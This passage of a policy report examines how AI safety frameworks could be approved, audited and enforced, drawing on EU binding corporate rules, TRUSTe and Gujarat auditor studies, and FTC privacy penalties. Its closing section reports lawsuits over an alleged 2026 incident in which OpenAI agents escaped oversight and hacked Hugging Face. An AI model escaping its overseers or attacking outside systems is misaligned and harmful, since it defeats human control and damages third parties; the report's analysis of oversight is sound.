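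The promise also covers companies outside Europe. A French inspector cannot force entry to an office in India, but refusing entry would break the group's own rules. The authority could then order the group to stop sending data there. The GDPR also allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for unlawful transfers. An AI regulator could copy this by making consent to inspection a condition of approval. This would be useful in Europe because most frontier developers have their main offices elsewhere.

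The authority that inspects a company may not be the one that led the review of its rules. The authority in the country the data comes from is responsible for each transfer. If the Irish authority approved a group's rules, the Polish authority would check data leaving Poland. This spreads the work, but the officials who spent months questioning the company may never see how it applies the rules in practice.

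#### How often do authorities use it?

The EDPB's register lists approvals of binding corporate rules but has no column for inspections, suspensions or penalties. The EDPB updates it from what companies report to their authorities. It therefore doesn't show how many of the listed groups have kept their promises.

Some of the largest fines for sending data out of Europe concerned transfers that did not rely on BCRs. Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 and TikTok €530 million in 2025 over transfers made under standard contract clauses. The Dutch authority fined Uber €290 million in 2024 for sending drivers' data to the United States without a valid legal tool for about two years.

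The absence of BCR cases among the best-known fines could mean that groups with binding corporate rules (BCRs) behave well, since a company willing to go through the application probably takes privacy more seriously than most. It could also mean that authorities settle problems quietly or rarely look for them. Because the absence fits all three explanations, it is not evidence of compliance or of failure. Authorities could help settle the question by publishing how many of these groups they inspect each year, how many audit reports they request and what they find.

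### Is approval worth the trouble?

Supporters of BCRs can point out that the rules have legal consequences well beyond those of a voluntary promise. Suppose a Spanish customer's data leaks from a group's Indian subsidiary. The customer can sue the responsible European company as though it had caused the leak. If the customer shows that they suffered damage and that a breach of the rules probably caused it, the company has to prove otherwise. Users have no comparable right to enforce an FTC consent order.

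However, the rules needn't let individuals sue over the details of training or audits, and the group may leave those details out of the version it publishes. A customer can claim compensation for a leak, but only an authority can make the company carry out the audit that might have prevented it.

Applying may itself do some good, because to answer months of questions a company has to find out where its data goes, appoint privacy staff, write a training course and decide who will conduct audits. Some companies would not otherwise have done this work. Arthur Cox's *New BCR co-operation procedure for supervisory authorities* (2025), another law firm's briefing, welcomes the clearer steps in the current procedure, which should help companies plan their applications.

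Critics can fairly call this a slow check of paperwork. Authorities do receive yearly updates and can reopen the approval after a major change, but the updates are mostly paperwork too. When the EDPB tightened its requirements in 2023, it told existing groups to revise their rules in time for the 2024 update and said that this wouldn't generally require a new approval. An authority could read an accurate copy of a company's rules every year for ten years without seeing whether staff obeyed them.

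BCR approval is good evidence that a group has made specific, enforceable promises and some evidence that it has begun to build a program. Evidence that the program works has to come from audits and inspections.

### Regulators that audit companies themselves

A privacy regulator can also start by examining what a company does. California's privacy agency, which voters created in 2020, has an audits division. Under its regulations, the agency may audit a company to investigate a possible violation, or because the company has broken privacy law before or uses data in a way that poses a significant risk. It can audit with or without notice. If the company won't cooperate, the agency can issue a subpoena or seek a warrant.

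An auditor who works this way can choose when to visit and can examine a running program, neither of which a regulator can do when reviewing a company's draft rules. The disadvantage is that an audits division can visit only a small share of the companies it oversees, while European authorities examine every group that wants BCRs, if only on paper. The possibility of an audit may make the other companies more careful, but only if they believe a visit is reasonably likely.

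In late 2011, Ireland's data protection commissioner spent about three months auditing Facebook's European headquarters in Dublin, with a technical expert to test the software. The commissioner's staff confirmed that apps could not get around users' privacy settings. But they concluded that relying on developers to follow Facebook's policies was not enough to protect the data of users who had enabled outside apps.

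Cambridge Analytica's supplier later exploited this weakness. The Irish audit had identified it more than two years before the supplier collected most of its data, and well before PwC's favourable reports. Yet Facebook did not announce an end to apps' broad access to data about users' friends until April 2014, and it let existing apps keep that access for another year, so the audit's finding did not lead to a repair in time. An audit needs to set a deadline for fixing each serious problem it finds, and someone has to return to test whether the repair works.

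### Approving an AI safety framework

Suppose a government required approval of safety frameworks, and a developer submitted one containing the promise on biological weapons. Officials could insist on a precise threshold, a definition of "every new model", and a named person with authority to stop a launch. They could ask biologists whether the proposed tests would detect a dangerous model. They could also compare developers' thresholds and question the loosest.

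This adequacy review would be useful but harder than the one for BCRs. Privacy authorities compare a group's rules with the GDPR, which already defines people's rights and companies' duties to them. An AI authority would have no equally detailed law on how much help with a pathogen is too much, so it would have to set the standard while applying it.

Liability would also be a weaker safeguard for AI than it is for personal data. A person whose data leaks can often tell which company held it, but investigators might never discover which model, if any, had helped someone make a weapon. Confirmation that the developer could pay compensation would mean little for harms on the scale OpenAI's framework describes. Regulators would therefore need to rely more on inspection than privacy authorities do.

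Approval could also be too slow. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy in six months, so a procedure that takes at least five months could approve a framework the company had already replaced. Treating major and minor changes differently, as the BCR system does, would help, provided the developer didn't decide which changes were major. Anthropic's longer testing interval, for example, could count as an improvement or as a looser deadline. An authority could receive every change before it took effect and have a few days to pick out those that needed a full review. A looser threshold shouldn't be approved just because the authority hasn't responded, since a short-staffed office would then approve the riskiest changes by default.

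After approving the framework, the authority would still not know whether the developer had tested a particular model before launch. It could make its first visit soon after the first release under the new framework, while the logs are recent and staff remember who decided what. Inspectors could then make the same checks as an AAL-2 auditor. The annual update should also report facts about practice, such as the number of releases, late tests, overrides and unresolved audit findings. The developer's directors could sign a version of the BCR acknowledgement, accepting that approval of the framework is not approval of any model.

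## Can a checker chosen and paid by the company stay honest?

An authority that approves a safety framework still needs someone to examine the developer's records afterwards. Under the Accord, the developer chooses that auditor, agrees the scope of the work and pays for it, much as Google and Facebook did with PwC. An auditor who reports a skipped biology test may lose next year's contract, and other developers may avoid a firm they hear is difficult. Illinois will ban fees that depend on the result, which stops a developer from paying extra for a clean report, but the developer could still replace an auditor who wrote a harsh one.

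Suppose an audit brings in $1 million a year, and the auditor expects a 90% chance of being rehired after a favourable report and a 50% chance after a critical one. A critical report costs the auditor $400,000 in expected income the next year alone. The auditor also has a reputation to protect, but leaving a problem out of the report damages it only if someone later discovers the problem.

Seals and certificates are also vulnerable to what economists call adverse selection. If a seal is easy to get, the companies that least deserve it have the strongest reason to buy it. A well-known company with a good record gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, while a company with bad practices may gain a lot.

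These incentives don't make every hired checker dishonest. Facebook chose Protiviti, which still reported gaps and weaknesses. The best evidence on how often checkers give in to such incentives comes from privacy seals and from factory pollution in India.

### The reviews TRUSTe didn't carry out

TRUSTe, founded in California in 1997, sold privacy seals that companies displayed on their websites. A visitor could click the seal to reach a TRUSTe page that confirmed the company's status and showed when it expired. TRUSTe told the public that it rechecked every company once a year to catch changes such as new tracking of users or a new owner.

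TRUSTe skipped more than 1,000 of these annual reviews between 2006 and January 2013, according to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc* (the company's formal name). TRUSTe's stated methods were better than those in many privacy assessments, since they included automated scans, interviews and manual tests of clients' websites. The FTC objected that TRUSTe hadn't used them when it said it would.

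According to The New York Times' *FTC Penalizes TRUSTe* (2014), TRUSTe replied that the missed reviews involved clients on multiyear contracts and made up less than 10% of the total. If so, TRUSTe owed more than 10,000 reviews over the period and carried out most of them. The contracts may also explain the lapse, because a client who has paid for several years in advance has no renewal date to prompt a review.

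The FTC's other charge suggests that some of the completed reviews were careless. TRUSTe became a for-profit company in July 2008, but some clients' privacy policies still described it as a non-profit in autumn 2013. TRUSTe had recertified clients whose policies contained this error, even though it was supposed to read those policies.

TRUSTe settled with the FTC in November 2014. It paid $200,000 and accepted a ban on misrepresenting its certification process, according to the FTC. It also had to give the agency more detail each year about its seal for children's websites and keep records of that work for ten years. The final order followed in March 2015.

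The complaint does not allege that the unreviewed companies misused anyone's data, so the harm to the public is unknown. But the lapses lasted about seven years. Anyone could click a seal and see a validity date, but not whether a review had taken place. A regulator that relied on certificates for AI developers could avoid this by asking each certification body for the dates of all its reviews and checking them against the certificates in force.

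### Were websites with a seal safer?

In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), Benjamin Edelman, then at Harvard Business School, looked for adverse selection by comparing sites that had a seal with sites that didn't, among about half a million of the web's most popular sites. The safety data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited each site automatically. The software entered a new email address in every form it found and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed each site's programs on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware.

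| Seal | Certified sites in the sample | Share of certified sites that failed | Share of uncertified sites that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% | 2.5% |

A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites have it more often than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 38 in 10,000 untrustworthy sites. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should therefore have trusted it slightly less after seeing the seal.

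Complex commercial sites are more likely to buy a seal and also more likely to fail an automated test, which alone could have produced this result. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. The gap shrank but remained statistically significant. It also held after he controlled for a site's popularity and type.

Edelman contrasts TRUSTe with BBBOnLine, which belonged to the Better Business Bureau, an American network that handles consumer complaints. BBBOnLine required applicants to join a local bureau and evaluated them in detail, while TRUSTe relied mainly on companies' own assessments. The contrast fits the theory that strict entry rules keep bad companies out, but the evidence is weak. Only three BBBOnLine sites failed, the difference from uncertified sites was not statistically significant, and the estimate for complex sites was in the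 opposite direction.

The study has other limits. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. SiteAdvisor also tested for things that TRUSTe's privacy seal didn't cover, so a site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes rated sites too harshly. It also said that one of the four bad sites Edelman named had never held a seal and was on TRUSTe's public list by mistake. Edelman answered the complaint about scope by saying that users took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. That is a fair reason to call the seal misleading, but it doesn't show that TRUSTe misapplied its own rules.

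Other figures in the study do bear on TRUSTe's diligence. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. It had reportedly revoked two certifications in ten years. TRUSTe cleared a company called Gratis Internet after complaints in 2004, but New York's attorney general later found that Gratis had sold data on 7.2 million users despite promising not to.

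TRUSTe's membership also seems to have worsened as it grew. None of its 28 members in January 1998 failed SiteAdvisor's later tests, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. Edelman had no record of how the early members behaved at the time, so this comparison assumes that good sites stayed good. BBBOnLine's slower program had issued only 631 certificates when it stopped accepting applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined. Its strictness may have made its certificates more accurate while hurting its business.

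### Safe Harbor claims and GDPR certificates

Some companies claimed approval they didn't have. Under the Safe Harbor agreement of 2000, an American company could receive personal data from Europe if it declared each year to the US Commerce Department that it followed a set of privacy principles. Galexia, an Australian consultancy, compared the government's list with what companies said on their websites. In 2008 the list had 1,597 entries, of which 1,109 were current and not duplicates. Only 348 of those met even the basic requirements for handling disputes. Another 206 companies falsely claimed to be members, and by 2013 Galexia's count of false claims was 427.

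Most of these companies had assessed themselves, so the figures mainly show what happens when nobody checks. Galexia also read websites and didn't examine how companies treated the data. Still, the authorities could have looked for false claims of membership every month by doing little more than comparing two lists. The FTC settled with 12 companies over lapsed memberships in early 2014, after Galexia had been publishing its counts for more than five years.

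The EU tried to build a stronger check into the GDPR. Under Article 42, a company can have specific uses of personal data certified against criteria that a privacy authority or the European Data Protection Board has approved. The company can't write its own test, which prevents the circularity in PwC's reports on Facebook. The certificate lasts at most three years, and an authority can order its withdrawal. Being certified doesn't reduce the company's legal responsibility.

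Article 43 requires each certification body to be accredited by the privacy authority or the national accreditation body, for up to five years at a time, and to show that it has the expertise and no conflict of interest. The certification body must also tell the authority why it grants or withdraws each certificate. If it neglects its duties, it faces a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, a maximum far above what TRUSTe paid the FTC.

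Uptake of GDPR certification has been slow. The first national scheme, in Luxembourg, was approved in May 2022, four years after the law took effect. Europrivacy, the first scheme valid across the EU, followed that October. The rules address vague criteria, stale certificates and unqualified certifiers, but the applicant still picks and pays its certification body. A study like Edelman's, comparing certified companies with similar uncertified ones, could test whether the other protections are enough.

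### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on who should choose and pay the auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a court order there has required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the state's pollution control board. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the board in 2009 and 2010, that tested a different arrangement. It included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, most of them textile factories, and randomly assigned about half to the new system.

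| | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average | A central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees ($900) |
| Rechecks | No routine rechecks | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |
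| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |

To measure honesty in the ordinary system, the researchers sent the same colleges to a sample of its plants near the end of the second year without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors had also placed 73% of their readings just below the limit, in a band where the colleges found only 19%. Honest errors would have fallen on both sides of the limit, so many auditors were probably inventing numbers. The low fees support this, since plants were paying much less than the roughly 40,000 rupees it cost to carry out a full audit of a typical textile plant.

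Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Auditing firms that worked under both systems in the same year reported more honestly at the plants the researchers had assigned them to, so the improvement came from the terms of the work and not just from better firms taking part. But auditors in the new system still reported too many particulate readings just under the limit.

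Six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants themselves. They expressed the results in standard deviations so that they could combine different pollutants. On average, plants in the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less than plants in the ordinary system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the research network that ran the study, reports a 28% reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The overall result also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the ordinary system. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

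The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, probably because honest reports put them at the greatest risk of a penalty. The board threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of its responses to readings above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of its responses to readings just over the limit.

The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Two comparisons suggest that the accuracy bonus and the rechecks each helped. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, and auditors in the ordinary system became more accurate after the colleges had rechecked one of their plants. Neither comparison was randomized, so both are weaker evidence than the main result.

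Gujarat's old audit system already had several of the protections that people now propose for AI. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could disqualify anyone who filed false reports. Auditors falsified reports anyway, because the board rarely had independent readings to compare with theirs. In a typical year, about 30% of eligible plants filed no audit, and the researchers suspect that these included some especially dirty ones.

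#### What Gujarat kept

The board's leaders approved the reforms in 2012, and the changes took effect in 2015 after the court agreed. Software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed fee. But 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, reported in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that the board had still not introduced on-site rechecks and that officials checked the reports at their desks instead. A former official told 3ie that the board had adopted the "practicable" suggestions and kept the rest for later. Lack of money and opposition from existing auditors may also have contributed. The statewide system therefore lacks one of the parts that made the trial work, and the 80% figure may not apply to it.

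Two other states considered the model and changed nothing. India's national rules of 2025 adopt only part of it. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that officials will assign projects to auditors at random and that auditors may not have financial ties to the companies they audit. But a company can also hire its own auditor to check its compliance, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025), and the rules leave payment to later guidelines. Nearly half the posts at the state pollution boards were vacant in March 2025, which makes rechecks hard to staff.

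### Would the same reforms work for AI developers?

Gujarat had 42 auditing firms in the first year of the trial. The market for frontier AI audits has only a handful, and several already work with developers. If an overseer had four qualified firms and had to exclude two because of their ties to a developer, choosing at random between the other two would still remove the main temptation, since neither firm could improve its chances of getting the work by being lenient. The shortage weakens the threat of disqualification more than it weakens random assignment, because auditors know that banning one firm in four would remove a quarter of the overseer's capacity.

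A new auditor needs longer to understand an AI developer than a textile plant. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may suit complex businesses, such as those financial auditors examine. An overseer could assign an audit firm to an AI developer for three years and forbid the developer to end the contract early. The auditor could then criticise the company in the first year without losing the contract. However, three years is also long enough for the auditor to become friends with the company's staff, which could make it less critical.

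Dates and records in an AI audit are easier to recheck than matters of judgement. A second team can compare the date of each biology test with the date of each launch and should get the same answer as the first. It would find it harder to recheck whether testers tried hard enough to draw out a model's abilities, because two competent biologists may disagree. Pollution auditors, by contrast, had standard instruments and a numerical legal limit. A bonus for accuracy would therefore suit the checks on dates and records, but on matters of judgement it could reward an auditor for guessing what the second team will say.

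In a market with six large clients, rechecking one audit in five would leave most developers' audits without a recheck each year. Rechecking part of every audit would make more sense. For the biological weapons promise, a second team could repeat two of the six checks in the AAL-2 example, with the two chosen after the first auditor has reported. An auditor who had faked one of the six would have a one-in-three chance of being caught each year.

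The kind of dishonesty probably differs too. Some Gujarat auditors seem to have invented readings because their fee didn't cover the cost of taking them. Large accounting firms and specialist AI testers have more to lose, so they are unlikely to invent a test result and more likely to accept a narrow scope or understate a serious fault. Random assignment should reduce that pressure, but the trial's 80% reduction in false reports doesn't predict the size of the effect in AI. Honest reports also might not change what developers do. The dirtiest plants cleaned up because the board could cut off their power, while a developer that breaks the Accord faces no penalty.

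### Copied reports, and pressure from the regulator

In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up whose software helps companies prepare for SOC 2 audits, of giving many customers near-identical reports that auditors approved with little checking. Delve denied this and said that independent auditors reach their own conclusions and issue the reports. The accusation and denial don't establish how the auditors worked, and similar wording doesn't either, because firms legitimately use templates for standard controls. The accounting profession's reviewers could settle such a dispute by checking the auditors' working papers for evidence of tests at each client.

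Replacing the company's influence over the checker with the regulator's can bias the checker against the company. Twitter hired EY to assess its privacy and security program under a 2022 FTC order, and EY later withdrew. In July 2023 the company, by then called X Corp., asked a federal court to end or change the order and to stop the FTC from questioning its owner, Elon Musk. It relied partly on testimony from an EY partner, who had felt that FTC staff were trying to influence the outcome before the work began. The court refused X's requests in November 2023.

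The order therefore survived, but the partner's complaint matters whether or not it was justified in that case. FTC staff had reasons to expect a bad report, because Twitter had lost many employees, including its heads of privacy and security. A regulator can legitimately tell an assessor which risks to examine, but not what to find. A firm that needs the regulator's approval for future work may struggle to distinguish between these kinds of instruction. Regulators could put all instructions to assessors in writing and let the company see them after the report is finished.

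Money can distort a regulator's judgement as well. Mongabay India reports that permit fees are the largest source of income for several Indian pollution boards, which gives the boards a reason to keep approving factories. Gujarat's use of software to assign auditors helps here, because neither officials nor plants choose them.

### Comparing the remedies

Brundage and colleagues list several ways to pay AI auditors without leaving the decision to the developer, including a fund run by a regulator, an industry levy, and payment by insurers or by large business customers. They don't recommend one, because they find little evidence on how well any of them works. They also want standard contract terms, so that developers can't shop around for an easy auditor, and a waiting period before people move between developers and auditing firms.

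| Remedy | Evidence | Main difficulty for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment by a third party | Strong as part of the Gujarat package, untested alone | Few qualified firms, some with ties to developers |
| Fixed fees from a pool | Strong as part of the package, untested alone | Someone must set a fee high enough for a thorough audit |
| Rechecks by a second team | Strong as part of the package, with a hint that they also help alone | The second team needs the same access to secrets |
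| Bonus for accuracy | Suggestive, from the trial's second year | No agreed right answer on matters of judgement |
| Rotation | Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reports | Each new firm has to learn a complicated company |
| Revocable accreditation | The threat did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest without rechecks | Banning one firm could leave too few |
| Auditor liability | Edelman argues for it, but no trial has tested it | The harm could far exceed what the auditor can pay |
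| Payment by insurers | No trial | Insurers may cap or exclude the largest losses |

The first three remedies support each other. If developers pay a fixed fee but still choose the auditor, they can choose a lenient one. If an overseer assigns auditors but never repeats their work, an auditor can keep the fee and do very little. A developer could also offer an assigned auditor another benefit, such as later consulting work, which is a good reason for the waiting period. An overseer could afford all three remedies. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit would cost roughly $1 million, so six audits a year would cost about $6 million. A levy could cover both the audits and the rechecks.

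Accreditation is still worth having, and so is rotation, which brings in people who haven't grown used to a company's habits. But in Gujarat, neither gave the board a way to detect false reports. Rechecks can reveal them, which makes the threat of losing accreditation believable.

Holding auditors liable is appealing because it costs nothing until one fails. TRUSTe told users in its terms not to rely on its certifications, and Edelman argues that a certifier should be liable for negligence if it vouches for a bad site. The same rule could discourage an AI auditor from signing off on a test it hadn't checked. But a firm with $20 million in assets can lose no more than that, whether the harm is $50 million or $50 billion, so liability is much too weak a deterrent for the worst outcomes. Cautious firms might also fill their reports with so many qualifications that nobody could use them. A fine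 for failing to do the promised work, like the GDPR's for certification bodies, would be easier to apply because nobody would have to wait for a disaster or prove what caused it.

An insurer that covers a developer has a reason to want an accurate report, since it pays if the developer's safeguards fail. This incentive should work reasonably well for common losses such as leaked customer data. It is probably weaker for a biological attack, which could cost more than the insurer is worth or fall outside the policy. The insurer might then pay for a careful audit of data security and ignore the biology tests.

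An auditor paid from a public fund would still depend on the developer's goodwill if the developer could decide each year how much to show. METR's need for good relations affected its report on four companies, and a publicly funded auditor would feel the same pressure. The overseer that assigns the auditor would therefore also have to set the minimum access, as New York's proposed audit bill would.

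## What happened when companies broke their commitments

Honest audit reports got results in Gujarat because the pollution board could cut off a factory's electricity. The FTC could also punish companies, since one that breaks a consent order can owe a penalty for each violation. Google, Facebook and Twitter all paid such penalties between 2012 and 2022. Their orders required outside assessments, but people other than the assessors exposed the violations.

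### Three penalties for broken privacy orders

Google had told users of Apple's Safari browser that they didn't need to opt out of its advertising cookies because Safari's default settings would block them. In February 2012, a Stanford researcher and The Wall Street Journal revealed that Google was getting around those settings. That August, when its FTC order was less than a year old, Google agreed to pay $22.5 million and disable the cookies. The penalty was the FTC's largest for breaking an order up to then, and equaled about five hours of Google's 2011 revenue. The settlement let Google deny liability, and one commissioner dissented for that reason.

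The FTC won this settlement by comparing what Google had told Safari users with what its code did, without having to judge Google's privacy program. Gray points out that the statement wasn't in Google's official privacy policy, and that the FTC also relied on Google's claim to follow an advertising industry code.

The Facebook case took much longer. Journalists first reported Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data in December 2015, but the FTC did not announce an investigation until March 2018, days after a former Cambridge Analytica employee's account led to much fuller reports. In July 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, or about 33 days of its 2018 revenue. The government alleged that Facebook had misled users about their control over their data and had failed to maintain a reasonable privacy program. Facebook settled without admitting or denying this, so no court ruled on whether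 the program was reasonable.

The settlement also changed who answers for privacy inside the company. An independent committee of directors now oversees it, and Mark Zuckerberg can't remove its members by himself even though he controls most of the votes. Zuckerberg and designated compliance officers must certify every quarter that the privacy program meets the order, and they risk personal civil and criminal penalties if they certify falsely. The company also has 30 days to report any incident that affects 500 or more users.

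Two of the five commissioners, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Slaughter, voted against the settlement. Chopra objected that it did not change the advertising business that rewarded Facebook for collecting so much data, and that it gave the company and its executives broad immunity for past violations. Slaughter wanted to take Facebook and Zuckerberg to court. The majority replied that a trial would take years and that the FTC would probably win less. Both sides had a point. The new order produced an assessment that listed gaps in Facebook's privacy program, which a lawsuit might not have achieved. But just over three years after it took effect, the FTC accused the company of breaking that order too.

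Twitter itself disclosed in October 2019 that it had targeted advertisements using phone numbers and email addresses that people had provided for account security. The FTC alleged that this had gone on since 2013 and that more than 140 million people had provided such details. In May 2022, Twitter paid $150 million, about 11 days of its 2021 revenue. It also agreed not to profit from the data it had collected deceptively and to offer ways to secure an account without a phone number.

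| Company | Who exposed the failure | From exposure to settlement | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | A researcher and a newspaper | 6 months | $22.5 million |
| Facebook | Journalists, later with a whistleblower from Cambridge Analytica | 3 years 7 months from the first report, 16 months from the fuller ones | $5 billion |
| Twitter | The company | 2 years 7 months | $150 million |

Nothing public suggests that an assessor tipped off the FTC in any of these cases, and the timing of the Google and Facebook cases fits the news reports. An assessor still may have done so, because the agency rarely reveals what starts an investigation. Gray notes that ProPublica tried and failed to find out what prompted the Google case. Gray wants the FTC to keep an internal record of where its privacy cases come from. An AI regulator could do this from its first case, and would soon learn whether its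 auditors or its whistleblowers were finding more problems.

### The attempt to reopen Facebook's order

The clearest case of an assessor's findings leading to action began on 3 May 2023, when the FTC proposed to tighten Facebook's 2020 order. It cited Protiviti's findings, the app-access fault that a Facebook engineer had noticed, and coding errors in the chat app Messenger Kids that let some children talk to people their parents hadn't approved. Much of this dated from before the 2020 order took effect.

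The FTC sought restrictions on the company, by then called Meta, rather than money. It proposed to bar Meta from profiting from data about users under 18, and to make it hold back new products and features until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy program fully complied with the order. The second restriction would have given an outside checker a say over launches, which none of the AI arrangements in force today does.

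The FTC can change an order if new circumstances or the public interest require it. Gray explains that a company normally has 30 days to respond, but Meta took 11 months. It called the proposal a political stunt, asked one federal judge to block it, then sued, arguing that the FTC's structure was unconstitutional. Neither attempt stopped the proceeding. Meta replied on 1 April 2024 in an 847-page filing. Most of the argument is blacked out in the public version, but in the headings Meta insists that it did more than the order required in almost every area, from staff training to vendor checks.

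Two years after proposing the changes, the FTC had not announced a decision. Protiviti's findings had led to a long legal dispute and, by Meta's account, repairs, but not to a penalty or new restrictions. An AI developer could release many models in two years.

### Why vague promises are hard to enforce

The Google and Twitter settlements rested on statements that the FTC could compare with the facts. A duty to run a "reasonably designed" program is much harder to enforce, because the burden of proof is on the FTC and the company can point to its policies, its training records and years of favourable assessments. Gray adds that once a company is under an order, the Department of Justice normally takes over any case for penalties, so the FTC no longer controls how the case is argued.

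Suppose one AI developer promises to maintain a reasonably designed program to address biological risks, and another promises to finish a named set of biology tests before it launches any model. Both then launch a model without testing it. A regulator could use the launch date and the test record to show that the second developer broke its promise. To make a case against the first, the regulator would need experts to explain what a reasonable company would have done. The developer would bring its own experts, and might argue that the model was a small update or that other tests made up for the gap.

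Precise promises have drawbacks, though. A developer that expects every broken promise to end in court will make fewer promises, or ones it can easily keep. The breaches that are easiest to prove may also matter least. Anthropic's three-day overrun on its testing deadline was a clear breach that apparently did little harm, while its weak testing methods could have hidden a dangerous capability without breaking any exact rule. A regulator therefore needs a general duty of care to cover poor work that meets every deadline, but it should expect to win most of its cases over missed deadlines.

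Even after a breach is proven, a court must decide how many violations it involved. According to Gray, the maximum penalty in 2018 was $41,484 for each violation of an FTC order, or for each day of a continuing violation. If Facebook had failed to make one supplier sign a privacy pledge, a court might count one violation and limit the penalty to $41,484. If it treated the failure as continuing for two years, the maximum would be about $30 million. Counting each of the more than 80 million people in the Cambridge Analytica data separately would give over $3 trillion, which no court would impose. Gray concludes that people overestimate how much the prospect of huge penalties deters companies. An AI law could avoid much of this dispute by defining each untested launch as one violation and setting a penalty that grows with the developer's revenue.

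Gray notes that penalty cases also face a five-year limit, with some doubt about whether it runs from the violation or from its discovery. Much of the Cambridge Analytica data collection took place in 2014, so a settlement in 2019 came close to that limit.

### Cases against AI developers so far

No court or regulator appears to have found that a frontier developer broke its safety framework, or to have fined one under California's SB 53 or the EU's AI Act. The existing cases are recent, and most concern the Hugging Face attack.

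| Action | What it concerns | Response or stage |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, from 24 August 2026 | Requests for information on compliance with the AI Act | An inquiry, with no accusation |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), 29 September | Alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law | OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" |
| Four advocacy groups, November | Allege unfair business practices by Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX | Allegations that no court has ruled on |
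| California's attorney general, 16 November | Alleges that OpenAI misled the public and created a public nuisance | OpenAI objects to being singled out |

None of the three lawsuits is a class action on behalf of people the attack affected. LASST, a legal nonprofit, argues that OpenAI is responsible for what its agents do (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Its suit relies on a California law, in force since January, that prevents a company that developed or used an AI from defending itself by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*). If the court agrees that the law applies, developers will find it harder to blame failures of their controls on an AI acting independently.

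The November suit by four groups is far broader. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the groups argue that the five companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems and that a court should step in. To rule on that, a judge would have to decide what counts as adequate control of a frontier model, which is the "reasonably designed" problem on a much larger scale.

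#### California's case against OpenAI

SB 53 played little part in the first response to the attack. State officials concluded that the attack didn't meet the law's threshold for reporting an incident (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks it was a mistake to settle for this narrower version of an earlier bill. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In *Trust but Verify*, policy researchers Ziosi and colleagues (2026) also want the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

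The attorney general, Rob Bonta, could still investigate under other laws. He opened a formal inquiry in September, and the California Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that it had demanded evidence from the company. Around the same time, Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at Anthropic too, according to *Rob Bonta* (Cheng, 2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November, exactly four months after Hugging Face announced that it had been hacked. The lawsuit came faster than any of the privacy settlements, but Bonta still has to prove his case.

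In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. The state makes these claims "on information and belief", meaning it believes them but has yet to prove them. It is suing under California's ban on unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and its public-nuisance law. The suit's title page doesn't cite SB 53.

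OpenAI doesn't dispute that the attack happened. The state has to prove that the company's public assurances were misleading and that its testing endangered the public. The claim about assurances should be easier to prove. If OpenAI promised constant monitoring and its records show hours when nobody was watching, the state can compare the promise with the records, much as the FTC did with Google's statement about Safari.

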